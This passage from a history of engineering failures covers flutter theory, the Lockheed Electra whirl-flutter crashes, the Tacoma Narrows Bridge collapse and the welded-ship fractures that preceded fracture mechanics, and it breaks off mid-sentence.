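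### Theodorsen's theory

The formula *AV*²*θ* leaves out the wake. Whenever a wing's lift changes, the wing sheds swirling air, and this wake alters the flow at the wing. The lift on a vibrating wing is therefore smaller than the steady formula predicts, and it lags behind the wing's motion. Herbert Wagner in Germany calculated in 1925 how lift builds up after a sudden change of angle, and Hermann Glauert in Britain published a calculation for oscillating wings in 1929.

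Theodore Theodorsen, a Norwegian-born engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's research agency, worked out a full solution in 1934. Theodorsen, in *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*, treated a wing that could rise, twist and move its aileron. He balanced three kinds of force: inertia, the restraint of the structure and the pressure of the air. The effect of the wake depends on one quantity,

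*k* = *ωb*/*V*,

where *ω* is the frequency in radians per second and *b* is half the chord. At *k* = 0.3, for example, the part of the lift that depends on the wake falls to about 69 per cent of its steady value and lags by about 15 degrees.

Theodorsen simplified the problem by solving only the borderline case, in which the vibration neither grows nor dies away. He then needed the air forces only for a regular oscillation and could solve for the airspeed. He ignored friction inside the structure because it helps damp the vibration, so leaving it out gives a lower, safer estimate of the flutter speed. Using tables, an engineer could follow his method and plot flutter speed against the ratio of the wing's natural frequencies. Theodorsen checked the general shape of his results by testing a rigid wing on springs in a wind tunnel.

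His work grew out of research on unsteady airflow, and he did not cite an accident as his reason for doing it. Boyd Perry later recomputed the numerical examples in this report and two later ones. He found some errors but still called the reports groundbreaking.

The theory was hard to use. *The Mechanical Aspect of Flutter* (1938), a review for engineers, described the quantity of theoretical material as bewildering and said that knowledge still fell short of a designer's everyday needs. Flutter kept causing trouble as aircraft became faster and their wings thinner. According to Eaglepubs' *Unsteady Aerodynamics, Aeroelasticity, & Flutter*, a 1956 NACA survey recorded 54 cases of flutter-related difficulties in American military aircraft.

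### The Lockheed Electra

Most of this work concerned wings, tails and control surfaces. Duncan (1952), in *The Library Shelf*, pointed out that an aircraft is a single system, so flutter is more accurately an instability of the whole aircraft. Two crashes at the end of the decade showed that engineers had to include the engines in flutter analysis.

The Lockheed Electra, an airliner with four turboprop engines (jet turbines that drive propellers), entered service in January 1959. On 29 September a Braniff Electra lost a wing over Texas, and 34 people died. On 17 March 1960 a Northwest Electra lost a wing over Indiana, killing 63. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) restricted the aircraft's speed three days later. Lockheed announced the cause on 12 May, after an investigation that cost $2.5 million, according to *Lockheed Electra wing failure investigation*.

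The investigators blamed propeller whirl flutter. A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, so if something pushes its axis upwards, the axis also swings sideways. If the mounting is flexible, the axis can therefore trace a circle, in the opposite direction to the propeller's rotation. The air can add energy to this motion because a propeller tilted up or down pulls harder on one side of its disc than the other, which turns it left or right.

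Suppose the axis circles with a tilt of *R* and a frequency of *ω*. In each circle the air adds an energy of 2π*BV*²*R*², and damping removes 2π*DωR*², where *B* measures the sideways turning effect and *D* the damping. The whirl grows when

*BV*² > *Dω*.

A damaged mounting is more flexible, so *ω* falls, damping removes less energy in each circle, and the whirl can begin at a lower speed. According to the website Adastron, the whirl died away in a sound aircraft, but with a weakened engine mounting it could grow, damage the structure further and approach the natural frequency of the wing, which then began to vibrate too.

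E. S. Taylor and K. A. Browne had identified this instability in 1938, while studying how to keep engine vibration from reaching the airframe. Aircraft designers had little reason to use the result, because no aircraft in service was known to have suffered from the instability for more than twenty years. WAHS's *The Electra Enigma* reports that whirl mode did not appear in any of more than 7,000 calculations for the Electra. Even a designer who knew the 1938 paper might have judged the Electra safe, because the aircraft damped the whirl when its mountings were sound. To find the danger, the designer would also have had to calculate the effect of a partly broken mounting.

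Engineers at the Langley laboratory of NASA, NACA's successor, tested a one-eighth-scale Electra in a wind tunnel. *Investigation of Propeller-Power-Plant Autoprecession Boundaries for a Dynamic-Aeroelastic Model* (Abbott, Kelly and Hampton, 1963) describes experiments on a four-engined model that varied the conditions affecting the whirl, including the rotation of the propeller. The theory correctly predicted the instability but was less accurate about the speed at which it began. *Wind-Tunnel Measurement of Propeller Whirl-Flutter Speeds and Static-Stability Derivatives* (Bland and Bennett, 1963) reports tests of a propeller and engine on a rigid support. The measurements showed the same trends as the calculations but differed somewhat in size.

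Theory and experiment disagreed more for a complete aircraft. *Experimental and Analytical Investigation of Propeller Whirl Flutter of a Power Plant* (Bennett and Bland, 1964) found large differences between the theory for an isolated engine and the results from the four-engined model, perhaps because of the wing. A moving wing tends to add damping, so calculations that left it out predicted that whirl would start at too low a speed, which was an error on the safe side for designers.

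Lockheed and Allison, which made the engines, still argued about who was responsible. According to Fourmilab, Lockheed pointed out that its C-130 transport had never had the problem, and Allison used the same fact to argue that the Electra's wing was at fault. Both could cite the C-130 because whirl flutter depends on the propeller, mounting and wing together. Lockheed spent $25 million strengthening the mountings and wings, and the FAA lifted its restrictions in January 1961.

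The Electra is a poor example of accidents creating a theory, because the mechanism, whirl flutter, had been described in print 21 years before the first crash. The crashes made it worth studying in detail. Houbolt and Reed (1962), in *Propeller-Nacelle Whirl Flutter*, called it a "heretofore unimportant" phenomenon and calculated how the stiffness and damping of the mounting affected it. American airworthiness rules later required manufacturers to show that a large airliner would stay free of flutter even if any single part of an engine's supporting structure failed.

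## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the argument over its cause

A new suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, twisted apart in a 42-mile-an-hour wind in November 1940. Aircraft engineers had been calculating flutter for 24 years by then, but the bridge's designers had treated the wind as a steady push from the side. The bridge was easily strong enough for that. By Stanton's constant, a 42-mile-an-hour wind presses on a flat surface with less than 6 pounds per square foot, whereas British engineers had allowed for 56 since the Tay Bridge fell.

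### Why decks became slender

A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables, and a girder or truss along the deck keeps a heavy vehicle from making a deep dip in the road. Engineers at first calculated the bending in this girder as if the cable kept its shape. Deflection theory, which Austrian engineers developed in the late nineteenth century, allowed for the change in shape. Where the deck sinks by a distance *w*, the cable takes over part of the load, and the bending moment in the girder falls by about

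*Hw*,

where *H* is the horizontal pull in the cable. This pull increases with the weight of the deck and the length of the span. In a long, heavy bridge the cables therefore do most of the stiffening, and the girder can be shallow.

Leon Moisseiff, a New York consultant who had worked on the Golden Gate Bridge, and his colleague Frederick Lienhard applied the theory to wind. A deck that swings sideways also rises slightly, like a pendulum, so its weight pulls it back and the cables carry part of the wind load. APS News' *November 7, 1940* (2016) reports that they expected the wind to push the deck sideways, not up and down.

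Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had proposed stiffening the Tacoma bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at a total cost of $11 million. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid plate girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $8 million. The main span was 2,800 feet long, so the girders' depth was only 1/350 of the span's length. The deck was 39 feet wide, or 1/72 of the span's length.

Deflection theory was correct for steady loads, and engineers still use it. Griggs (2022) argues that Moisseiff's mistake was to extend it much further than other engineers had, to a deck so light and narrow that forces outside the theory became important.

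### Earlier bridges in the wind

Wind had been damaging suspension bridges for more than a century.

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Year | Effect of the wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dryburgh Abbey, Scotland | about 260 | 1818 | destroyed |
| Menai, Wales | 580 | 1826 | damaged |
| Brighton Chain Pier, England | 255 | 1836 | partly collapsed |
| Wheeling, Ohio River | 1,010 | 1854 | destroyed |
| Niagara-Clifton, Niagara River | about 1,260 | 1889 | destroyed |

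The Open University attributes the collapse at Brighton to the same weakness as at Tacoma, a deck that twisted too easily. A reporter for the Wheeling Daily Intelligencer saw the Wheeling bridge's deck rise, fall and twist before it broke up. According to Ohio County Library, technical publications recorded the bridge as just another one wrecked by a storm.

John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable in wind. But the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* recounts that by the 1930s the leading designers blamed earlier bridge failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed those failures four months after the Tacoma collapse and concluded that lessons of this kind "had simply been forgotten" by engineers.

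Forgetting the old failures was part of the problem, but the federal investigators also found that engineers had not expected the forces that wrecked small, light bridges to affect one as large as Tacoma. Moisseiff could have learned from the old cases to make the deck heavier and stiffer, but he could not have calculated from them how much heavier or stiffer it had to be.

### The morning of 7 November

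The deck bounced in moderate winds even during construction, by as much as 5 feet. After the bridge opened in July 1940, engineers tied the girders to 50-ton concrete blocks with cables, which soon snapped. They also tried inclined stays and hydraulic buffers, with little effect. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, tested models for the bridge authority and occasionally saw one twist. He later told reporters he had thought that if the real bridge ever did this, "it would be the end of the bridge".

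Early on 7 November the wind was blowing at 38 miles an hour, and by ten o'clock it had reached 42. The deck was rising and falling in short waves, 38 times a minute, through a total of about 3 feet. Shortly after ten the motion suddenly changed. The two halves of the main span began twisting in opposite directions, about 12 times a minute, tilting the road by up to 45 degrees each way.

Farquharson walked out along the centre line, which hardly moved, to rescue a dog from an abandoned car, but the dog bit him and would not leave. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of road fell into the water. Most of the remaining span followed about six minutes later, and the dog was the only casualty.

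Farquharson timed the twisting with a stopwatch at 12 twists a minute. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found that video copies of the famous film show 18, because the technicians who made them assumed the camera had run at 24 frames a second when it had run at 16.

### The 1941 investigation

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate: Othmar Ammann, a leading bridge designer; Theodore von Kármán, the aerodynamicist who had worked on buckled plates; and Glenn Woodruff, another bridge engineer. They completed their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), in less than five months. They found that the materials and workmanship were good and that the bridge could safely resist the steady forces designers usually considered. It failed because it was extremely flexible and could absorb little energy from its own motion.

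The investigators thought that turbulence had probably caused the vertical bouncing, and that the twisting had probably begun when a metal band slipped on the north cable. Ties attached to this band held the cable to the deck at mid-span. When the two halves of the deck twist in opposite directions, the cables have to shift lengthwise at the middle, and the ties had resisted that movement.

The report also contained an experiment by Louis Dunn of the California Institute of Technology. He let a model of a short length of the deck twist in a wind tunnel and measured how quickly the twisting died away, and found that above a critical wind speed it grew instead. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, considered this report the most accurate account of the collapse and suspected that too few people had read it. The investigators' summary may have made Dunn's result easier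 to miss, because it emphasized flexibility and turbulence and said only that twisting, once started, tended to grow in higher winds.

Farquharson continued testing for more than a decade. He and his colleague Vincent built section models of several bridges, and the models of both the original Tacoma deck and the Golden Gate deck twisted violently. This showed that the instability was not limited to one bridge or to solid girders. Around 1955 engineers added a horizontal truss along the bottom of the Golden Gate deck, but Scanlan still considered the bridge only marginally stable in a cross wind.

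### Why resonance does not explain the twisting

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* compared the bridge to a pendulum that someone taps at the right moments. Physics textbooks later adopted this explanation, called resonance, in which a force that repeats at a structure's natural frequency can build up a large vibration. Farquharson had also at first described an "intense resonant oscillation".

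A steady wind can supply a repeating force. When air passes a blunt object, it forms vortices, or swirls, which break away alternately from the top and bottom. Their frequency is

*f* = *SU*/*D*,

where *U* is the wind speed, *D* the depth of the object and *S* a number that depends on its shape. Billah and Scanlan, in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*, compared this frequency with the motion of the bridge in 1991. With *S* at 0.11, a wind of 42 miles an hour (61.6 feet per second) and a girder 8 feet deep,

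*f* = 0.11 × 61.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.85 cycles per second,

which they rounded to 1. The bridge twisted at 0.2. For the vortices to break away that slowly, the wind would have had to drop to about 10 miles an hour.

The earlier vertical motion, at 0.63 cycles per second, was closer to the frequency at which the deck shed vortices. That frequency can also shift to match the motion of a deck that is already moving, and Cheruku (2018) reports that engineers believe this caused the bridge's bouncing in normal service. The resonance explanation may therefore be partly right about the bouncing, even though it fails for the twisting that destroyed the bridge.

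The effect of wind speed also doesn't fit resonance. If the wind speeds up, the vortices form too often to match the bridge's natural frequency, and a resonant vibration should weaken. Feldman (2003), in *What to Say About the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, found that the twisting instead became stronger as the wind increased. Feldman, a physicist, also complained that Billah and Scanlan's paper had not reached most of his colleagues after twelve years.

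### Twisting with negative damping

In torsional flutter, the twisting deck changes the airflow so that the air adds energy to the vibration instead of damping it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this with one equation,

*θ*″ + (*d* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0,

where *θ* is the angle of twist, *θ*′ its speed and *θ*″ its acceleration. The natural frequency is *ω*, in radians per second. The structure's own damping is *d*, and *a* is the effect of the wind, which depends on its speed. The size of the vibration changes in proportion to

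e^((*a* − *d*)*t*/2),

where *t* is time in seconds. If *a* is less than *d*, the twisting dies away. If *a* exceeds *d* by 0.02 per second, for example, the twisting doubles in 69 seconds, or about 14 of the bridge's five-second cycles.

The right-hand side of this equation is zero, and the force comes from the deck's own motion. Resonance would need a repeating force on the right-hand side, which would act even if the deck were still. The bridge vibrates close to a natural frequency in both cases, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

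The wing in the previous chapter needed two motions to flutter, but the Tacoma deck could gain energy from twisting alone.

### From wings to bridge decks

By 1940 engineers had a theory of flutter for thin wings. They also had one result for a blunt object outside aviation, the engineer Jacob Den Hartog's 1932 explanation of why power lines coated in ice "gallop" in a steady wind. Bridge designers had not connected this work with their own structures.

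The collapse brought together specialists in aeronautics and bridge engineering. Von Kármán and Dunn came from aeronautics. Archives West's *United States Public Roads Administration Advisory Board* record shows that Farquharson and Ammann later sat with von Kármán and the aerodynamicist Hugh Dryden on a board that coordinated suspension bridge research. Robert Scanlan worked on aircraft flutter during the Second World War before he turned to bridges.

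They could not simply copy the aircraft equations, because Theodorsen's theory assumes that air flows smoothly over a thin wing, whereas air breaks away from the edge of a blunt girder. Friedrich Bleich of Columbia University nevertheless applied Theodorsen's formulas to the Tacoma bridge in 1948. Scanlan considered this a clear mistake.

Scanlan and his student Tomko measured the forces instead. In *Airfoil and Bridge Deck Flutter Derivatives* (1971), they hung a model of a short length of deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it moving, and recorded how quickly the motion grew or died away. They checked the method on a wing section, for which they already had a theory, and then tested several shapes of deck. From the measurements they obtained flutter derivatives, numbers that relate the lift and twisting force to the deck's movement.

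The most important number for Tacoma is *A*₂*, which describes the air's damping of the twist. Per unit length of deck, the air supplies a twisting force of

*ρB*⁴*ωA*₂**θ*′,

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *B* the width of the deck. If *A*₂* is negative, this force opposes the motion. If it is positive, the force adds energy, and the twisting grows once

*A*₂* > 2*ζI*/(*ρB*⁴).

Here *ζ* is the structure's damping ratio and *I* is its moment of inertia per unit length. Scanlan reported in *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* that *A*₂* changes from negative to positive in many decks as the wind speed increases.

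The value of *A*₂* depends on the ratio *U*/(*NB*), where *N* is the twisting frequency in cycles per second. An engineer can therefore find the critical ratio on a small model and convert it into a wind speed for the full bridge. For the shape of the Tacoma deck the critical ratio is about 4, which gives

*U* = 4 × 0.2 × 39 ≈ 31 feet per second,

or 21 miles an hour. The wind on 7 November was twice as fast. Doubling the twisting frequency would have doubled the critical speed, and this is why designers now make decks stiff against twisting.

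The method can predict how a bridge will behave before it is built. Scanlan cited two groups of researchers whose predictions came within 10 per cent of the measured response of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge. But engineers still have to measure the derivatives for each new shape, much as they have to find the constants in Basquin's law for each new metal. Scanlan also warned that air may flow differently around a small model than around a real deck, and considered this problem unsolved.

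### Vortices that cross the deck

Flutter derivatives describe the force without explaining how the air produces it. In 2000 the Danish engineer Allan Larsen proposed a mechanism, building on wind-tunnel observations by Kubo and colleagues in Japan.

Suppose the upwind edge of the deck is rising. As the deck passes the level position, a vortex forms on top, just behind the girder. Its low pressure pulls the edge further up. The vortex then drifts downwind at about a quarter of the wind speed. Once it passes the middle of the deck, it pulls the other side up, which also adds energy to the twisting if the deck has started to rotate back. When the deck tilts the other way, the same thing happens underneath.

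At 42 miles an hour, a vortex would have crossed the 39-foot deck in about 2.5 seconds, half of a five-second cycle. It would have passed the middle just as the deck reached its greatest tilt, adding energy all the way across. At 21 miles an hour, it would have taken a whole cycle to cross, and the gains and losses would have cancelled. This lower speed matches the critical speed from the wind-tunnel tests.

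Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, found direct evidence of a large vortex in the film, where dust from the broken road shows it moving over the deck. They also found that Larsen's model does not match the damping measured in stronger winds. Their computer simulations showed a wide area of low pressure spreading behind the upwind girder as well as a drifting vortex. A model that included both fitted the 1941 measurements better, but it had four adjustable parameters, so its good fit is weaker evidence than Larsen's simple prediction of the critical speed.

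### What started the twisting

Engineers still disagree about why the motion changed so suddenly. The slipped cable band is a plausible cause. APS News reports that the bridge had withstood winds of 50 miles an hour in October without trouble, which suggests that something in the bridge changed on 7 November.

Some mathematicians look for the cause in the vertical motion. The engineers' equation assumes that forces grow in proportion to movement, but this is not true of a real suspension bridge when the movement is large. Energy can then pass from bouncing into twisting. The mathematician Joseph McKenna proposed that the hanging cables went slack as the deck rose, which would let a small change in the wind produce a large jump in motion. But Farquharson, who was on the bridge, reported that the cables stayed tight. Green and Unruh also object that McKenna's models assume a regular force without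 explaining where it comes from.

*Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) presents a newer nonlinear model that uses the Tacoma bridge's dimensions. It quotes Scanlan's remark that "some fortuitous condition" had changed the motion, and treats this as an admission that aeroelasticity has no satisfactory explanation. The criticism is fair to the extent that it concerns Scanlan's account of how the twisting began, but it doesn't undermine his account of how the twisting grew. Even if the first twist took its energy from the bouncing, the wind still had to supply enough energy to keep the deck twisting for an hour.

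*A theoretical approach to the interaction between buckling and resonance instabilities* (2008) proposes a third explanation, which combines buckling under wind pressure with resonance from gusts, but it leaves the comparison with real bridges to later work. Nobody measured the air pressure on the deck on the morning of the collapse, so the question may be impossible to settle.

The replacement bridge opened in October 1950, before anyone had proposed most of these explanations. It has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the road that let air through. The trusses make the deck much harder to twist, and the openings reduce the pressure difference between its upper and lower sides.

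## Welded ships and fracture mechanics, 1943 to 1961

On the night of 16 January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at its builder's dock in Portland, Oregon, a few days after finishing its sea trials. The air was almost still and the harbour was calm. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from a British welding research body, reports that the noise of the fracture carried a mile. The crack ran across the deck and down both sides, and the two halves hinged on the bottom plating until the middle of the ship rose clear of the water.

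Engineers calculated that the average tensile stress in the deck had been 68 MPa (about 9,900 pounds per square inch), less than a third of the stress at which ordinary ship steel yielded. When a second tanker, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New York that spring, the Secretary of the Navy appointed a Board of Investigation.

### How many ships broke

The *Schenectady* was part of a wartime building programme that mainly produced Liberty ships (a standard type of cargo vessel) and T2 tankers. American yards welded the hull plates edge to edge instead of overlapping and riveting them. Welding saved weight and time, and the Board later said the yards could not have built so many ships so quickly without it.

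The Board published an interim report in June 1944 and a final report dated July 1946. The U.S. Coast Guard reprinted the interim report in its *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944). TWI gives the final report's count of fractured ships, and Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, gives the final report's figures for losses and deaths.

| | To April 1944 | Final report |
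|---|---|---|
| Welded ships examined | 2,993 | 4,694 |
| Ships with fractures | 432 | 970 |
| Ships with a complete fracture of the main deck or bottom | 20 | 25 |
| Ships lost | 6 | 8 |
| People dead or missing | 10 | 26 |

About one ship in five cracked, but only about one in 590 was lost. Many later accounts give much higher losses. Erdogan (2000) counts 233 ships lost, and the French engineering school IMT Mines Albi gives 362. Such figures may come from confusing serious fractures with sinkings.

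### Why cracks started and why they kept going

A ship's hull bends like a girder. When a wave lifts its middle, the deck stretches and the bottom is compressed. The Board's engineers bent five ships by shifting the load inside them, and the stresses they measured agreed with the usual calculations. Ships had therefore broken even though designers had calculated the average stress correctly and nearly all the steel met its specification.

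The fractures began at notches, places where the shape of the metal changed abruptly. Liberty ships had square-cornered hatches, and the corners concentrated stress as the sharp shoulders Rankine studied had done on railway axles. Poor welds also created notches. Some left a gap in the middle of a joint, and a welder could start a crack by touching an electrode to the plate. According to TWI, half the fractures in T2 tankers began in welds away from any design feature that would concentrate stress.

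Investigators at the National Bureau of Standards found several causes together in one cracked ship, and it is hard to single out any one of them. Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, traced the crack to an opening near the top of the hull, where a weld ended at a sharp change in thickness. A drop of weld metal had hardened the steel beside it, and the torch used to cut the plate had made the plate's edge more brittle. The temperature was 45°F, and the ship was in rough seas.

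Officials attributed 25 per cent of 2,504 fractures to bad workmanship, 55 per cent to bad design and 20 per cent to both, according to UNC Charlotte's summary of a history by Christopher Tassava. These categories leave out the steel, but the Board ultimately concluded that fractures needed both a notch and a steel that was sensitive to notches at the ship's operating temperature.

Small cracks became disasters in welded ships because the plating was continuous. In a riveted hull, a crack that reaches the edge of a plate has to start again in the next one, but in a welded hull it can run straight across the joint. From 1944 the Board had lengthwise riveted joints added to the decks of Liberty ships, so that a crack crossing the deck would meet a gap in the metal.

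These riveted crack arresters also provided evidence about why cracks spread. Williams and Ellinger reported that the joints were very effective, and concluded that a crack kept running mainly because its own tip was a severe notch. If the cracks had spread because the broken plates shifted their load to the remaining ones, a riveted joint would have made little difference.

Many engineers had first suspected that stresses locked in by welding caused the failures. A report by the Board's research committee, reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1945), shows that most of the committee's results up to then concerned these stresses. In 1946 the Board decided that the stresses did not contribute materially to the failures, which was probably too strong a conclusion. In the 1950s Alan Wells of the British Welding Research Association pulled apart wide,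 cold plates with notches in the welded joint. Plates left as welded could break at a low stress, while plates he had heated afterwards to relieve the locked-in stress did not.

### Cold steel and the 15 foot-pound test

In Britain, Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, studied the steel for the Admiralty's investigation of welded ships. She found that warm ship plate stretched before it tore, but that over a range of falling temperatures it began to snap instead, leaving a flat, bright surface. In the Tipper test, a machine slowly pulls a strip of plate with a notch in each edge until it breaks. The experimenter repeats this at different temperatures and records how much of the broken surface looks crystalline. Because the pull is slow, the test showed that cold steel could snap without being struck, as it had in the *Schenectady*.

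American investigators mostly used the Charpy test, in which a pendulum swings down and breaks a small notched bar. The lower the pendulum rises on the far side, the more energy the bar has absorbed. Williams and Ellinger tested plates from 48 damaged ships this way, usually breaking four bars at each temperature. V-shaped marks on the plates' broken edges pointed back to the start of each fracture, so Williams and Ellinger could tell plates where a fracture had begun from plates where one had stopped.

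| | Fracture began | Fracture stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Energy absorbed at the temperature of the accident, plates at least ¾ inch thick (foot-pounds) | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| The same, thinner plates (foot-pounds) | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Temperature at which thinner plates absorbed 15 foot-pounds | 112°F | 53°F |

These are averages, and individual plates in the two groups overlapped. But every plate in which a fracture began had to be at 69°F or warmer to absorb 15 foot-pounds, and most of the ships had broken at 30 to 40°F. The standard tension test, which buyers of ship steel relied on, did not reveal this weakness. Williams and Ellinger also found no marks of fatigue in any of the hull plates, so the ships had not failed the way railway axles did.

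Williams and Ellinger chose 15 foot-pounds partly from experience and partly because the American boiler code already used it as a minimum. It also meant they did not have to judge whether a broken surface looked brittle. By the early 1950s engineers were using the temperature at which a steel absorbed 15 foot-pounds as a guide to where brittle fractures could start. TWI reports that the figure worked for the wartime steels but was too low for steels with different alloying or heat treatment. Engineers also could not use it to calculate how long a crack a plate could tolerate.

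### Inglis and the sharp hole

Charles Inglis, an engineer at Cambridge, had calculated the effect of sharp corners thirty years before the *Schenectady* broke. He presented his paper of 1913 to the Institution of Naval Architects, whose members designed ships. For an elliptical hole in a wide plate, the greatest stress is

σ_max = σ(1 + 2√(*a*/ρ)),

where σ is the stress in the plate far from the hole, *a* is half the hole's length across the direction of the pull, and ρ is the radius of its end. For a round hole *a* equals ρ, which gives three times the average stress, as Kirsch had found. For a crack 100 mm long with a tip radius of 0.05 mm, the formula gives about 64 times the average.

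Real plates with sharp cracks can carry some load, but this formula implies that the slightest load should break them, because the stress becomes infinite as the tip becomes perfectly sharp and ρ approaches zero.

### Griffith's energy balance

Alan Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, avoided the difficulty in 1920 while studying how scratches weaken machine parts. He calculated the energy a crack needs to grow, rather than the stress at its tip.

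Take a plate of unit thickness, with a crack of length 2*a* right through it. The metal on either side of the crack goes slack, which releases stored energy of

πσ²*a*²/*E*,

where *E* is the stiffness of the material. But separating the material to make two new faces takes energy of

4*a*γ,

where γ is the energy needed for each unit of surface. The cost rises in proportion to the crack's length, while the energy released rises with the square of the length. A short crack therefore stays put and a long one runs. The change comes where a little extra length releases exactly as much energy as it costs:

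2πσ²*a*/*E* = 4γ, so σ = √(2*E*γ/(π*a*)).

The stress that breaks the plate is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length. Griffith checked this on glass, which breaks with almost no permanent stretching. He cracked thin glass bulbs and pumped them up until they burst. As crack length increased from 0.15 to 0.89 inches, the bursting stress fell from 864 to 366 pounds per square inch. The stress multiplied by the square root of half the crack's length stayed nearly constant, between about 228 and 251.

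The formula fails badly for steel. If γ is 2 joules per square metre, a reasonable value for iron, the formula predicts that a crack only a tenth of a millimetre long would have broken the *Schenectady*'s deck at its calculated stress. Steel can withstand much longer cracks because the metal near the crack tip yields, which uses up energy.

*Catastrophic failures propagate field of fracture mechanics* recounts that George Irwin of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory and Egon Orowan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently extended Griffith's theory to allow for this in the late 1940s. They replaced the surface energy 2γ with the total work needed to extend the crack by a unit of area, *G*_c, most of which goes into deforming the metal:

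σ = √(*EG*_c/(π*a*)).

An engineer has to measure *G*_c for each metal, but does not need to work out the deformation at the tip in detail.

### Irwin's stress intensity

In the mid-1950s Irwin returned to the stresses around the crack. He showed that close to the tip of any crack that a load pulls open, the stress follows the same pattern. At a small distance *r* straight ahead of the tip, it is

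*K*/√(2π*r*).

The shape of the part and the size of the load affect only the number *K*, which he called the stress intensity. For a crack of length 2*a* through a wide plate,

*K* = σ√(π*a*).

The crack runs when *K* reaches a critical value, the fracture toughness of the material. This agrees with the energy balance, because *G*_c equals the square of the toughness divided by *E*. An engineer can break a cracked specimen in the laboratory, calculate the material's toughness, and use it to predict when a different crack in a different structure will run, a prediction that could not be made from a Charpy test.

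Suppose a cold steel plate has a toughness of 40 MPa√m and carries a stress of 100 MPa. The crack runs when

*a* = (40/100)²/π = 0.051 m,

so its full length is about 10 cm.

| Toughness (MPa√m) | Stress (MPa) | Crack length at which the plate breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 10 cm |
| 40 | 50 | 41 cm |
| 20 | 100 | 2.5 cm |

Halving the stress makes the critical crack four times as long, and halving the toughness makes it a quarter as long. At the same toughness, the *Schenectady*'s average stress of 68 MPa would give a critical length of 22 cm. But its fracture began at a bad weld, where a detail of the design raised the stress. If that detail tripled the stress, a crack of about 2.5 cm would have been enough to start the fracture.

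The loss of the tanker *Capitan*, which broke in two off the American coast in December 1948, shows the effect of temperature. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, found three old, rusted cracks in a steel bar along the top edge of the hull, where the ship had earlier bumped against something like a mooring post. The cracks had caused no trouble at the time. Then, during a northerly gale, the air temperature fell from 69 to 34°F in twelve hours. The cold made the steel more brittle, lowering its toughness. It also shrank the exposed top edge while water at 78°F kept the hull below it warm, which increased the tension around the cracks and so raised Irwin's *K*. One of the cracks then ran through the ship.

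### Did the ships produce the theory?

Many engineers learn that the Liberty ship failures led to fracture mechanics, and some evidence supports this. *The past, present, and future of fracture mechanics* calls the brittle fracture of large welded structures, including bridges and oil tanks as well as ships, "a major spur" to the theory from 1940 onwards. AFGROW, which provides software for calculating crack growth, notes that the Navy wanted to understand the cracks in ship plate, and Irwin worked in the Navy's laboratory.

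But Irwin went there in 1937 to lead a group working on projectiles and the targets they penetrate, not to study ships, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2002). The University of Illinois' *George Rankin Irwin* reports that in July 1946 he took over an investigation of brittle fracture that had been running for about five years. If so, it began in about 1941, before the *Schenectady* was built. The central idea of fracture mechanics was older still, since Griffith had published his energy balance in 1920 after working on scratches and glass.

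The timing fits the usual story poorly in another way. The Board dated its final report 15 July 1946, the same month that Irwin took over the investigation, and declared in it that the epidemic of fractures had already been curbed. The Board credited changes to existing ships, better designs for new ones and better work in the shipyards. None of these needed a theory of cracks. Engineers could have rejected a square hatch corner using Inglis's formula alone, and shipbuilders had already known to avoid such corners in riveted ships.

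The theory did not end such failures. The T2 tanker *Pendleton* broke in two in 1952 at the part of its hull on which it had earlier run aground. In 1966 the *Daniel J. Morrell*, a sixty-year-old riveted ore carrier, split during a storm on Lake Huron, and only one man survived, as The Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021) recounts. Later, a barge less than a year old broke almost in half while leaving a dock in New York State. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, partly blamed the barge's steel, which the American Bureau of Shipping had approved.

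According to Erdogan, materials specialists did most of the research on the ships, and they identified brittleness at notches. This fits the results, since the ship failures clearly led to the crack arresters, the large programme of Charpy tests and the effort to write better specifications for steel. The failures also gave the Navy a reason to keep funding fracture research, which may have helped Irwin, but there is much less evidence that they gave him his ideas.

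### Rocket casings and ordinary steel

Irwin's theory became a practical tool after another series of failures. In the late 1950s American manufacturers made casings for solid-fuel rockets from very strong steel, so that the walls could be thin. Some casings burst during pressure tests at stresses well below the yield stress. If such a casing has a toughness of 60 MPa√m and carries 1,000 MPa, the critical crack is only 2.3 mm long, which an inspector could easily miss. The stronger steel made casings more vulnerable to cracks because designers loaded it more heavily, while its toughness did not rise in proportion.

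*Griffith's Legacy to Alloy Design and Beyond* (Gerberich et al., 2021) associates the growth of basic research with the space race of these years. A committee of the American Society for Testing and Materials, led by Irwin, the engineer Paul Paris and others, developed a standard test of fracture toughness. Aerospace engineers needed such a test because, unlike shipbuilders, they could not simply choose a thicker, softer steel. Paris also worked on how cracks grow under repeated loads.

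The theory also suited rocket steel better than ship steel. Irwin's formulas assume that the metal is elastic except in a small zone at the crack's tip. To keep that zone small, the standard test requires a specimen with a thickness of at least

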